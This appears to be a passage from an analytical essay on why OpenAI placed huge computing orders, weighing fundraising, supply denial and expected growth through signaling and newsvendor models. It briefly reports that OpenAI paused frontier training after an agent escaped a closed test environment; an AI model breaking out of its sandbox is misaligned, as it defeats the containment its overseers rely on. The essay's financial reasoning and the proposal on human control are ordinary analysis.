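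The evidence that new capital leads to the next announcement is weaker, because it rests on the order of events. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in an October 2024 funding round and at $500 billion a year later, when current and former employees sold shares. OpenAI announced its deals with Oracle and Nvidia between those two valuations, and announced more deals soon after the second. Peche objected that the higher valuation came from a sale of only 1.3% of the shares.

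Yet revenue grew slightly faster than the valuation. Investors valued OpenAI at about 42 times its 2024 revenue in the first of these transactions and about 38 times its 2025 revenue in the second. Sales growth alone could therefore account for the increase. The announcements may still have helped, perhaps by persuading investors that the growth would continue, but the higher valuation is not evidence that they did.

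### The dispute over circular deals

Peche compared Nvidia's planned investment to giving a friend money to buy lemonade from one's own stand and then declaring a profit. The comparison leaves out money from other sources. Kahn cited an estimate by NewStreet Research that each $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. At least $25 billion of that would have to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders or other investors, so Nvidia's sales would also depend on whether OpenAI could keep finding that money.

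Some of Nvidia's other deals are more circular. Kahn cited a report that Nvidia had agreed to pay Lambda, a cloud company, $1.3 billion over four years to rent about 10,000 of Nvidia's own chips. Lambda had bought the chips with a loan secured on them.

Critics often recall the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment. According to Kahn, just before the bubble burst in 2001, Cisco and Nortel's customer financing exceeded 10% of their annual revenue. For the five largest makers together, it exceeded 123% of their earnings. Many customers failed and left the makers with bad debts. Kahn thought that customer financing accounted for a relatively small share of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. An investment in shares also puts less financial pressure on OpenAI than a loan would, because OpenAI does not have to repay it on a fixed date.

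The telecom precedent shows what can happen if demand disappoints. It is weak evidence of motive, since telecom companies that sincerely expected internet traffic to grow rapidly also borrowed from their suppliers.

Vendor financing can make good sense when the supplier knows its customer better than a bank does. A chip designer can see whether a customer is using the chips it has already bought and how much engineering work it is doing for the next ones. AMD had this kind of knowledge because OpenAI was already using its chips and had helped design one of them. In Kiplinger's *AMD Stock Surges on OpenAI Deal*, Su explains the warrant by saying that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make the deployments succeed, and that AMD wanted it to have a stake in the result. OpenAI gave a similar reason, that the warrant would "further align strategic interests".

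AMD had its own reason to be generous. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it had only about 5% of the market for AI processors in late 2024, and others would notice that OpenAI was a customer. AMD has since treated several other companies similarly. In February 2026 it gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price, also tied to 6 GW. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reported in July that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In October AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta, following $3 billion from Nvidia, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026).

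This makes the OpenAI warrant weaker evidence for the fundraising explanation. Meta has a large and profitable advertising business, so if it gets the same terms, they probably reflect competition between suppliers more than any special need of OpenAI's. OpenAI may still value the shares more than Meta does because it has less cash, and so could have been more willing to promise 6 GW to get them.

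### What announcements and contracts tell investors

Investors know that OpenAI wants their money, so they should not simply believe its plans. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much someone can learn from "cheap talk", a message the sender loses nothing by sending, when the sender wants them to do more than the facts justify.

Suppose that OpenAI needs between 0 and 100 GW, with every amount equally likely. Investors want to fund exactly what it needs, but OpenAI always wants 10 GW more. An exact figure is not credible, because a company that needed 40 GW would ask for 50. Investors can still believe a vaguer message. If OpenAI reports only whether its need is below or above 30 GW, investors will fund the middle of the reported range, which is 15 GW or 65 GW. A company that needs exactly 30 GW would like 40, halfway between the two offers, so it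 is indifferent between them. A company that needs less prefers 15, and one that needs more prefers 65, so neither has a reason to lie. But if OpenAI wanted at least 25 GW more than it needed, investors could learn nothing from any message.

On this view, investors should treat a 10 GW letter of intent as a sign that the company has big plans, not as a literal figure. The model also poses a problem for the fundraising explanation, because its investors understand the sender's motive, allow for it, and on average fund the right amount. Exaggeration brings OpenAI extra money only if real investors allow for it too little. That may well happen during a boom, but critics have to show that it does.

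Contracts are more informative than announcements because they can be expensive for a company that is bluffing. Spence (1973) made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but productive people find education easier, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

A data center lease can work the same way. Suppose a lease will cost its tenant $10 billion if demand fails to appear. A company that believes its own forecast puts the chance of failure at 20%, so it expects to lose $2 billion. A company that privately doubts its forecast puts the chance at 80% and expects to lose $8 billion. If looking confident saves either company $5 billion in financing costs, only the company that believes its forecast will sign the lease, though both would be willing to issue a press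 release.

OpenAI's defenders can therefore point to the Oracle contract and the sites that developers are building for it, which are hard to explain as publicity. These commitments also show why the legal terms of the AMD deal matter so much, since OpenAI bound itself to only a sixth of the announced total.

A lease is weaker evidence if somebody else will bear the loss. If a supplier agreed to cover three quarters of it, the believer would expect to lose $0.5 billion and the doubter $2 billion, and both would sign. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio might have this effect, depending on what OpenAI would owe Nvidia afterward. Bankruptcy can have the same effect. If OpenAI's owners have $50 billion at stake and the company fails, they lose that $50 billion whether its unpaid leases total $100 billion or $300 billion. Once a company has bet its survival on a forecast, signing larger contracts adds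 little to its owners' losses if the forecast is wrong.

### Altman's exchange with Gerstner

OpenAI's best-known defense of its spending came on the *BG2* podcast on October 31, 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI shareholder through his investment firm, Altimeter Capital, asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could take on $1.4 trillion in commitments. *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Altman as quickly becoming defensive. Altman replied that revenue was well above that figure and told Gerstner, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." He added that he would love to see people who predicted OpenAI's collapse bet against its shares and "get burned".

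When Gerstner asked how OpenAI would pay its bills, Altman answered that plenty of people wanted its shares. That reply appeals to people who favor the fundraising explanation, though Altman may also have just been irritated. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025) recounts that he then made a business case for the spending, calling it a "forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing, that OpenAI would become an important cloud provider and maker of consumer devices, and that AI would create huge value by automating science. He acknowledged that OpenAI could stumble, and said that revenue might fall short if it could not get enough computing.

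Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the same episode that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's largest investors, so he was not neutral, but he had seen plans that the public had not.

Altman could have made these claims whether or not they were true, and his record since then is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was almost exactly the reported $13 billion, so he was wrong if he meant the total for the year. He may have meant the pace of sales at the time, which runs ahead of the annual total in a fast-growing company. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might exceed $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman answered, "How about '27?" OpenAI had earlier predicted reaching that level in 2029. By September 2026, annualized revenue was about half that level and growing fast, so 2027 no longer looks far-fetched.

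An accurate forecast can attract investors just as well as an exaggerated one. The exchange shows that Altman was willing to promote OpenAI's prospects aggressively, but not that he had enlarged the computing plans to attract investors.

### Raising money for a plan one believes in

Much of the behavior that critics point to is also what we would expect from someone who sincerely believed AI would transform the economy but didn't have enough cash. To raise money, that person would announce ambitious plans, court investors and gladly accept nearly free shares from AMD.

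Stein (1996), in *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World*, asked how managers should choose projects when the stock market misprices their company. If they care about its long-run value and can raise money easily, they can sell overpriced shares, turn down bad projects and keep the cash. Mispricing has more effect on which projects they choose if they care about today's share price or if the company is short of funds. OpenAI is short of funds, and employees who sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 had an interest in the current price.

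Aghion and Stein (2008) described a related effect in *Growth versus Margins*. In their model, a company can focus on increasing sales or on making more profit per sale. A manager who cares about the share price will pursue growth when investors are watching growth, and investors have good reason to watch growth if they know the company is pursuing it. This feedback can make the company's sales and output swing widely without any outside shock.

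This suggests a version of the fundraising explanation in which nobody exaggerates. OpenAI would sign binding leases and build the data centers, but it would build more of them than if its investors cared more about profit. Real sites and costly contracts are good evidence against the charge that the announcements are empty, but not against this version. But someone who expected transformative AI would also put growth first, whatever investors preferred, so OpenAI's continuing losses are consistent with either account.

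## The case that OpenAI expects to need the capacity

The simplest defense of OpenAI's orders is that the company expects to use what it has ordered. It may think ordinary sales will keep growing quickly, or that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and create uses for computing that hardly exist today. Altman drew on both forecasts in his exchange with Gerstner.

If ordinary sales are enough to explain OpenAI's computing orders, the orders are weak evidence of how soon the company expects transformative AI.

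### Growth in ordinary sales

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has made the best version of the sales argument. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) compared the power drawn by OpenAI's computers with its annualized revenue and found that both had roughly tripled each year. She concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have gained customers faster with more computers.

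Power is an incomplete measure of computing because newer chips do more work per watt. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, converts OpenAI's power figures into estimated H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The table combines the two sources.

| End of year | Power in use | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | H100 equivalents | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
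|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | 103,000 | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | 386,000 | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | 1,743,000 | $11,500 |

Revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, but revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%. Friar's pattern therefore holds only if one measures computing by electricity. It also doesn't show whether growth in computing caused growth in revenue or the reverse. More computing may have let OpenAI serve more customers, but more customers would also have brought in the money to rent more computing.

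The steady ratio of about $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt allows a rough check on whether sales could justify the orders. The plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom total 26 GW if OpenAI carries them all out. They involve different chips, so the total does not count the same machines twice. To support 26 GW at that ratio, OpenAI would need revenue of $260 billion a year, about five times its annualized revenue in September 2026. Revenue would have to grow by about 66% a year to reach that level by the end of 2029, when the Broadcom plan is due to finish. It has recently been growing much faster, so OpenAI could expect to use 26 GW without expecting transformative AI. If growth slowed to 30% a year, however, revenue would not reach $260 billion until about the start of 2033.

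Demand was still rising in late 2026, though unevenly. The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* that revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter, after a period of slower growth. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business users' requests to large reasoning models had tripled in seven months. These models work through problems in steps and typically handle harder tasks. The increase in requests is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI has no use for more machines, although request counts don't measure computing or money.

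Friar also wrote that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears and builds flexibility into its contracts. That description fits the AMD agreement, in which only the first of six gigawatts is binding, better than the $300 billion Oracle agreement. She published her account a few weeks before Amazon and Nvidia agreed to invest, so she had investors to persuade too.

### Expecting transformative AI

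In 2023 Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. OpenAI ended that year using 0.2 GW. Its plans have grown enormously since then, so that belief alone cannot explain their present size, although OpenAI's leaders may now expect AI to surpass experts much sooner.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more specific in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*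 (2026) that one unreleased model had reached 0.732.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. The unreleased model was less than a fifth as far from that range as it was from GPT-4. He also thought a rush of basic advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Anyone who believed this in August 2026 would have had a good reason to lease 8 GW in Ohio, although most of that campus will open well after 2028.

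Pachocki's figures carry more weight than a slogan would because, as he acknowledged, publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this was a real disadvantage for OpenAI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also pointed out that the scores had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The large gains started with GPT-5.3. So when OpenAI signed most of its big deals in the autumn of 2025, its released models showed little progress on the measure that Pachocki now considers central. They had improved a great deal through other kinds of training, and OpenAI may have foreseen the later gains, but the 2026 scores are not evidence of what its executives believed when they placed the orders.

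OpenAI may also want more machines because AI could soon do much of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's work and where they remained uneven. If agents can run useful experiments with little supervision, the number of researchers would no longer limit how much computing OpenAI can use, and it could use capacity beyond what its customers demand.

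Long lead times strengthen the argument. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, compared computing to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil supply. Lehane (2026) wrote that models were improving within months while new computing took much longer to install, so the government should secure now what it would need later. He was asking for government capacity, and OpenAI might hope to sell the models that ran on it, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that expected sudden jumps in its own models' abilities. Oil in a reserve sits unused most of the time, and a company that thought this way might likewise hold idle machines without wanting to deprive others of them.

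### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that society had to choose deliberately where this led. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

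Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. They did write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

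The proposal is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders take superintelligence seriously as a near-term prospect. Executives who expected only more subscribers would have less reason to discuss limiting superintelligence. They would still have some reason, because shared rules would hold back competitors as well as OpenAI, a reputation for caution could help with regulators, and investors may value a company more if they think its products could become dangerously powerful. The proposal also contains no number, so it commits OpenAI to very little.

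An action that costs money is more convincing. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that the company was worried about what its models could already do, but it is weaker evidence about the computing orders, because OpenAI placed most of them about a year earlier.

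If strict limits kept OpenAI from training models beyond some threshold, it would need fewer machines for frontier training, though it could still use them to serve customers with the models it was allowed to have. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also anticipates periods in which it has to solve safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. A company that had ordered capacity only for a race to superintelligence would have to worry about paying for it during such a pause, unless growing sales gave it another use for the machines.

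### Research and serving customers

OpenAI's use of its existing computing is a check that depends less on its public statements. Epoch AI found that in 2025, the latest year with estimates, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research, including training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Research had taken a larger share in 2024. *Can AI companies become profitable*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, put the share for inference at 40%.

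OpenAI's accounts point to a somewhat larger share for research. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited documents that OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025. It booked $10.59 billion of this as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. Research made up 64% of those two categories combined. OpenAI booked another $527 million as sales and marketing. Even if all of that went to serving free users, serving free and paying users together would account for only 38% of the Microsoft bill.

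These categories may not match how OpenAI used the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud computing spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion. That is less than the Microsoft total, which therefore probably included something besides computing. Together, the three estimates suggest that customers used between a third and a half of the computing.

The computing that OpenAI uses to serve customers supports the argument that it expects to need the capacity for ordinary sales, and this use has grown quickly. OpenAI's total power use tripled in 2025 and inference took a larger share of it than before, so the power used to serve customers must have more than tripled.

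Research computing is harder to assign to either forecast. Epoch AI found that the final training of a released model took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments because they do not know which ideas will work. A company that expected transformative AI would want many experiments, but a company that only wanted to keep its subscribers would also need a good number, because customers leave when a competitor has a better model.

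OpenAI may not have chosen how its computing was split between research and customers. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the split depends on how demand compares with what an AI company expected when it ordered its computing. If demand is lower, more of the machines are left for research, and if it is higher, serving customers leaves fewer. A large research share could therefore mean that OpenAI was preparing for transformative AI, or that it had sold less than it planned.

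The next figures should be more informative because the total is growing so fast. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The June note for PitchBook listed only $15 billion for 2026, but its schedule was probably incomplete, since OpenAI had already spent more than that in 2025.

### Why Amodei would not buy a trillion dollars of computing

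It seems natural for a company that expects transformative AI very soon to buy as much computing as it can. Patel put this to Amodei, who had a hunch that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within a year or two. He meant AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, running in great numbers. He gave this a 90% chance within ten years.

Amodei was less sure about when the revenue would come. Companies take time to adopt new software, and a drug that AI invents still has to go through trials and be manufactured. He thought revenue in the trillions might come one or two years after the technology, and could imagine it taking five, though he doubted it would.

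Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annualized $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order its data centers a year or two before it knew whether the growth would last. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, which is $750 billion a year short of that computing bill.

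Amodei therefore planned for hundreds of billions in revenue and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. Patel objected that a rival might buy the trillion dollars of computing and pull ahead. Amodei conceded that having more computing would bring some gain, but answered that the rival might go bankrupt first. Patel also suggested that a company with a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on AI research or have them start businesses.

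Patel thought Amodei's caution made sense for someone who expected trillions of dollars in value in about ten years. Amodei disagreed and said he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. He also pointed out that the industry was tripling the capacity it built each year and might add around 300 GW in 2029, which would cost at least $3 trillion a year. That spending is consistent with his forecast, though he would not risk a trillion dollars on Anthropic's behalf.

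Amodei had an interest in making Anthropic look prudent and its competitors reckless, and he said that some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". His argument would hold even if that accusation were wrong, because it relies only on a long lead time and a loss large enough to destroy the buyer.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers study the same problem using a newsvendor, who must buy papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a paper costs her $1, sells for $3 and is worthless the next day. Each sale she misses because she runs out loses her $2 in profit, and each unsold paper loses her $1.

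She should keep adding papers as long as the next one is worth more on average than it costs her. If demand exceeds the quantity *q* she already has, one more paper earns her $2. If it does not, she loses $1. She should stop when the chance of the first outcome times $2 equals the chance of the second times $1. Rearranging this gives the general rule, which is to buy up to the quantity *q* at which

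P(demand ≤ *q*) = cost of buying too little / (cost of buying too little + cost of buying too much)

Both costs are per unit. The ratio here is two thirds, so she should stock enough to satisfy everyone on two days out of three. If demand can take only a few values, she should choose the lowest one at which the left side is at least equal to the ratio.

The buyer's beliefs affect only the left side of the equation. The right side depends on the profit at stake and on who pays for any excess, so two buyers with the same forecast can sensibly order very different amounts.

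Amodei gave a plausible cost of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing. In a simplified example, he described a company that spends $100 billion on computing, half of it for research, and has $150 billion in revenue. At that ratio, a gigawatt that costs $12 billion a year brings in $18 billion if the company needs it, for a profit of $6 billion. If nobody needs it, the company loses the full $12 billion.

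Suppose two companies are ordering computing capacity for 2029. Each will need 10 GW if sales grow in the ordinary way, and 40 GW if transformative AI arrives and customers pay for it in time. One company, the believer, thinks the technology is 80% likely to arrive, and the other, the doubter, thinks it is 40% likely. Both think that if it arrives, there is a 75% chance that revenue will follow in time. The believer therefore estimates a 60% chance of needing 40 GW, and the doubter estimates 30%. The believer would bear the whole loss on unused machines, but the doubter's suppliers have agreed to cover five sixths of its loss.

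| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of needing 40 GW | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that 10 GW is enough | 40% | 70% |
| Cost of each gigawatt too few | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Cost of each gigawatt too many | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Ratio in the newsvendor rule | 33% | 75% |
| Best order | 10 GW | 40 GW |

The believer orders only 10 GW because the 40% chance that this is enough is above its 33% threshold. Another 30 GW would lose it an average of $36 billion a year. The doubter orders 40 GW because the 70% chance that 10 GW is enough is below its 75% threshold, and the extra capacity gains it an average of $12 billion a year. If the two companies swapped contracts, the believer would order 40 GW and the doubter 10 GW.

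The believer in this example would order 40 GW even while bearing the whole loss if it became more than two thirds sure of needing that much. A higher profit per gigawatt could also change its order. If the company already had all the research capacity it needed, every additional gigawatt could serve customers and, by Amodei's figures, would earn a profit of $24 billion instead of $6 billion. The ratio would rise to 67%, and the believer would order 40 GW.

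Patel's point about rivals has a similar effect. If each missing gigawatt cost $30 billion because a competitor would take the lead permanently, the ratio would be 71% for a company that bore its own losses, and even the doubter would order 40 GW. A company that thinks transformative AI is unlikely could therefore still place a very large order to avoid being without computing if it does arrive.

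The simple rule leaves out bankruptcy, because it treats the thirtieth unused gigawatt as no worse than the first. In Amodei's case, at some point one more unused gigawatt bankrupts the company, which also loses all the profit it might have made later. A buyer who cares about surviving should therefore buy less than the rule suggests. Once a company is past that point, its owners have little more to lose, so they have an incentive to buy more.

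If Friar's account is right, OpenAI has tried to reduce its own cost of buying too much capacity by renting instead of owning and by committing capital in stages. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus may reduce that cost further. Under the newsvendor rule, a lower cost of overbuying would lead OpenAI to place larger orders, whatever it believes about transformative AI.

The size of a company's order is therefore only weak evidence of whether it expects transformative AI soon. Suppose companies that expect it place large orders 60% of the time and companies that don't do so 40% of the time, because their contracts and finances vary. An observer who starts at even odds should be 60% confident that a company expects transformative AI soon after seeing a large order, and 40% confident after seeing a small one.

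Total spending on computing is weak evidence of how firmly OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to need the capacity. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic's revenue was only $4.5 billion, so it spent about $1.51 on computing for every dollar of sales, compared with $1.25 at OpenAI. Anthropic has since moved to secure more computing as demand for its models has grown.

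## What evidence could separate the motives

The size of OpenAI's orders is weak evidence of its motives. Better evidence would be an action that is likely under one motive and unlikely under another. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than another. A ratio of 20 would be strong evidence even to a skeptic, and a ratio of 1 would favor neither explanation. In the earlier example of large orders, with chances of 60% and 40%, the ratio was 1.5.

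### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI publicizes a letter of intent that obliges nobody to buy or deliver anything. The memory letters were non-binding in this way, according to The Deep Dive, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, stood beside the companies at the announcement. An observer who starts out thinking the four explanations equally likely must then estimate, for each one, how probable such a letter would be if that were OpenAI's main motive. The figures below are invented to show the method.

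| Main motive | Probability before | Chance of such a letter | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Supply denial | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| Expected transformative AI | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Expected sales growth | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each one by 0.35 gives the last column. Fundraising gets the highest chance because a company trying to raise money benefits from the announcement itself. Supply denial gets a lower chance because a supplier that has promised nothing can sell to other buyers. A company that expected transformative AI would want guaranteed delivery, while one that expected sales growth might sign a letter first and work out the details later.

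Fundraising is the most likely explanation, but at 43% it is still more likely to be wrong than right. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who started with 10% for supply denial and 30% for each of the other explanations would end with 8% for denial and 50% for fundraising.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way if it is independent. OpenAI signed letters with Samsung and SK hynix on the same day, presumably for the same reasons. Counting the letters as two observations would raise the probability of the fundraising explanation to 62%, although the second letter adds hardly any information.

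### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what OpenAI would probably do under each explanation. The fundraising column describes a company that exaggerates its plans. If OpenAI actually built more than it needed because investors wanted growth, its contracts and sites would look more like those in the sales column.

| Evidence | Supply denial | Fundraising | Expected transformative AI | Expected sales growth |
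|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding or non-binding terms | Supplier must hold capacity, OpenAI may decline it | Mostly non-binding | Binding, with guaranteed delivery | Binding at first, optional later |
| Publicity or secrecy | Could go either way | Wide publicity | Secrecy where possible | No strong preference |
| Exclusivity clauses | Ban on selling to rivals | None needed | Priority for OpenAI's orders | Priority at most |
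| Idle capacity | Lasting, even while rivals are short | Little, because much is never built | Little, because research absorbs it | Temporary, after weak sales |
| Subletting or releasing capacity | Refuses rivals even at a good price | Releases it quietly | Keeps it for research | Rents it to anyone who pays |
| Timing | When supply is tight or a rival is about to order | Shortly before funding rounds | After research advances | After demand rises |
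| Private forecasts against public ones | Expected use is below the order | Expected use is below the announcement | Expected use is as high as announced, or higher | Both follow expected sales |
| First cut when money tightens | Inputs that rivals can easily replace | Announced plans without contracts | Side products and marketing | Long-range research and distant sites |

A company trying to deny supply has to bind the supplier but would prefer not to bind itself. Its ideal contract would be an option that required Samsung to keep memory available but let OpenAI decline to buy it. A company that expected transformative AI would worry most about not getting the machines, and would accept an obligation to pay in return for a firm delivery date. Ordinary sales growth is easier to predict one year ahead than five, so a company planning for it would favor a firm order for the near future and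 options after that.

OpenAI's public announcements of its computing deals are limited evidence of its motives. Any buyer has reason to keep quiet before signing. Afterward, a company trying to raise money has an obvious reason to announce the deal, while one that thought it had seen transformative AI coming before its competitors would rather not alert them. A company trying to deny supply to rivals might do either, because an announcement could discourage them or prompt them to buy whatever was left. The decision to announce also isn't OpenAI's alone, and AMD's shareholders and South Korea's government had their own reasons to welcome an announcement.

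An exclusivity clause would be much stronger evidence of denial if it stopped Samsung from selling ordinary memory to Google or Anthropic. A buyer that only wanted memory for itself would have no use for such a ban and could ask for priority delivery instead. The clause would have to cover standard products, because OpenAI could reasonably forbid Broadcom to sell other companies the chips that OpenAI had helped to design.

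Idle machines also need checking, because they may just be waiting for a building or a power line. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM prices* (2026) mentions that many data center processors were sitting unused in warehouses in November 2026. It would count against OpenAI if capacity was ready to run but stayed idle for a long time while rivals were asking for it.

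OpenAI's response to those requests would be even stronger evidence. If it had simply overestimated its sales, it should be glad to rent the machines to Anthropic. Turning down $12 billion a year for an idle gigawatt would be hard to explain except by supply denial or an extreme fear of running short later. A refusal is less suspicious if OpenAI is using the machines for research, or if the company it leases them from forbids subletting. If OpenAI had inflated its plans to impress investors, it would happily give up the capacity, but discreetly, since a public surplus would undermine what it had told them.

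The timing of announcements is easy to observe but can be misread as evidence of a fundraising motive. Suppose a company raises money every six months, and a critic counts any announcement in the two months before a funding round as suspicious. About a third of announcements would qualify even if the company picked its dates at random. Financing and construction would also coincide without a fundraising motive, because a developer wants to know that its tenant has cash before it starts to build.

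Private forecasts would separate the explanations best, since they show what OpenAI believed when it placed the order. A forecast somewhat below the order would be weak evidence, because the newsvendor rule can justify ordering more than the expected need. Suppose instead that an internal forecast put even the highest plausible need at half the amount ordered. Assume the chance that such a forecast exists is 40% if the motive was fundraising or denial, 5% if it was expected sales, and 2% if it was expected transformative AI. After seeing the forecast, an observer who had already taken the publicized letter into account would assign 63% to fundraising, 32% to denial, 4% to sales and 1% to transformative AI. That would leave only a 5% chance that OpenAI expected to use the capacity, but the forecast would not help to choose between fundraising and denial. To distinguish those two, one would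 need to know how OpenAI treated rivals who wanted the surplus.

A company short of money shows its priorities by what it cuts. If OpenAI expected transformative AI, it should protect the computing it uses to train new models and give up side products first. If it expected only more subscribers, it should protect the machines that serve them. If it wanted to deny supplies to rivals, it would keep memory, which they cannot easily replace, and give up inputs they could find elsewhere. If it had exaggerated its commitments to please investors, it could reduce the announced total without canceling any machines it meant to use, especially if investors had begun to prefer caution.

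### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

All these predictions depend on what OpenAI stands to lose. A company that builds a data center with its own money loses that money if customers don't come, but a tenant loses only what it owes under its contract.

Suppose a developer spends $40 billion on a site and OpenAI agrees to rent it for $10 billion a year for five years. If OpenAI must pay for all five years, it risks $50 billion, and signing is good evidence that it believes its forecast. If it can leave after one year for a $5 billion fee, it risks $15 billion, and the developer and its lenders bear most of the risk. Either deal could be announced as a $50 billion agreement. The cheaper it is to leave, the more likely OpenAI is to sign whatever its motive, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

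OpenAI relied heavily on other companies' capital in early 2026. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), citing The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements, reports that the company had no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities on March 31. Its first-quarter capital spending was $46 million, less than that of the business software company Salesforce. Brockman testified in May that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). First-quarter capital spending was less than half a percent of that average. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and joint ventures such as Stargate supplied the computing capacity.

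A company without debt can still have large obligations. Dina put OpenAI's purchase commitments at about $665 billion, mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips. Rent can be as hard to escape as loan payments. Rolfes argued in April that OpenAI's obligations, which he put at over $1.15 trillion, "do not flex downward" when revenue falls.

The gap between $665 billion and $1.15 trillion is probably mostly due to what each figure includes. Rolfes's entries for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent computing capacity to OpenAI, add up to about $710 billion. That is fairly close to the smaller total, especially since OpenAI had already paid part of the $710 billion. His other entries are for Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, and much of the amount announced for them depended on a term sheet, a letter of intent or purchases that OpenAI could still decline. If this explanation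 is right, his claim that the obligations are fixed applies to little more than half of his list.

Even the $665 billion is an upper limit on what OpenAI would lose, because it could use some of the capacity, sublet some and perhaps cancel the rest for a fee. Its commitments are therefore weaker evidence of what it believes than if it had spent the same amount on building data centers itself. Spending by Oracle and the developers is better evidence of what they believe, but they may believe either that OpenAI's forecasts are right or just that another tenant would take over the site.

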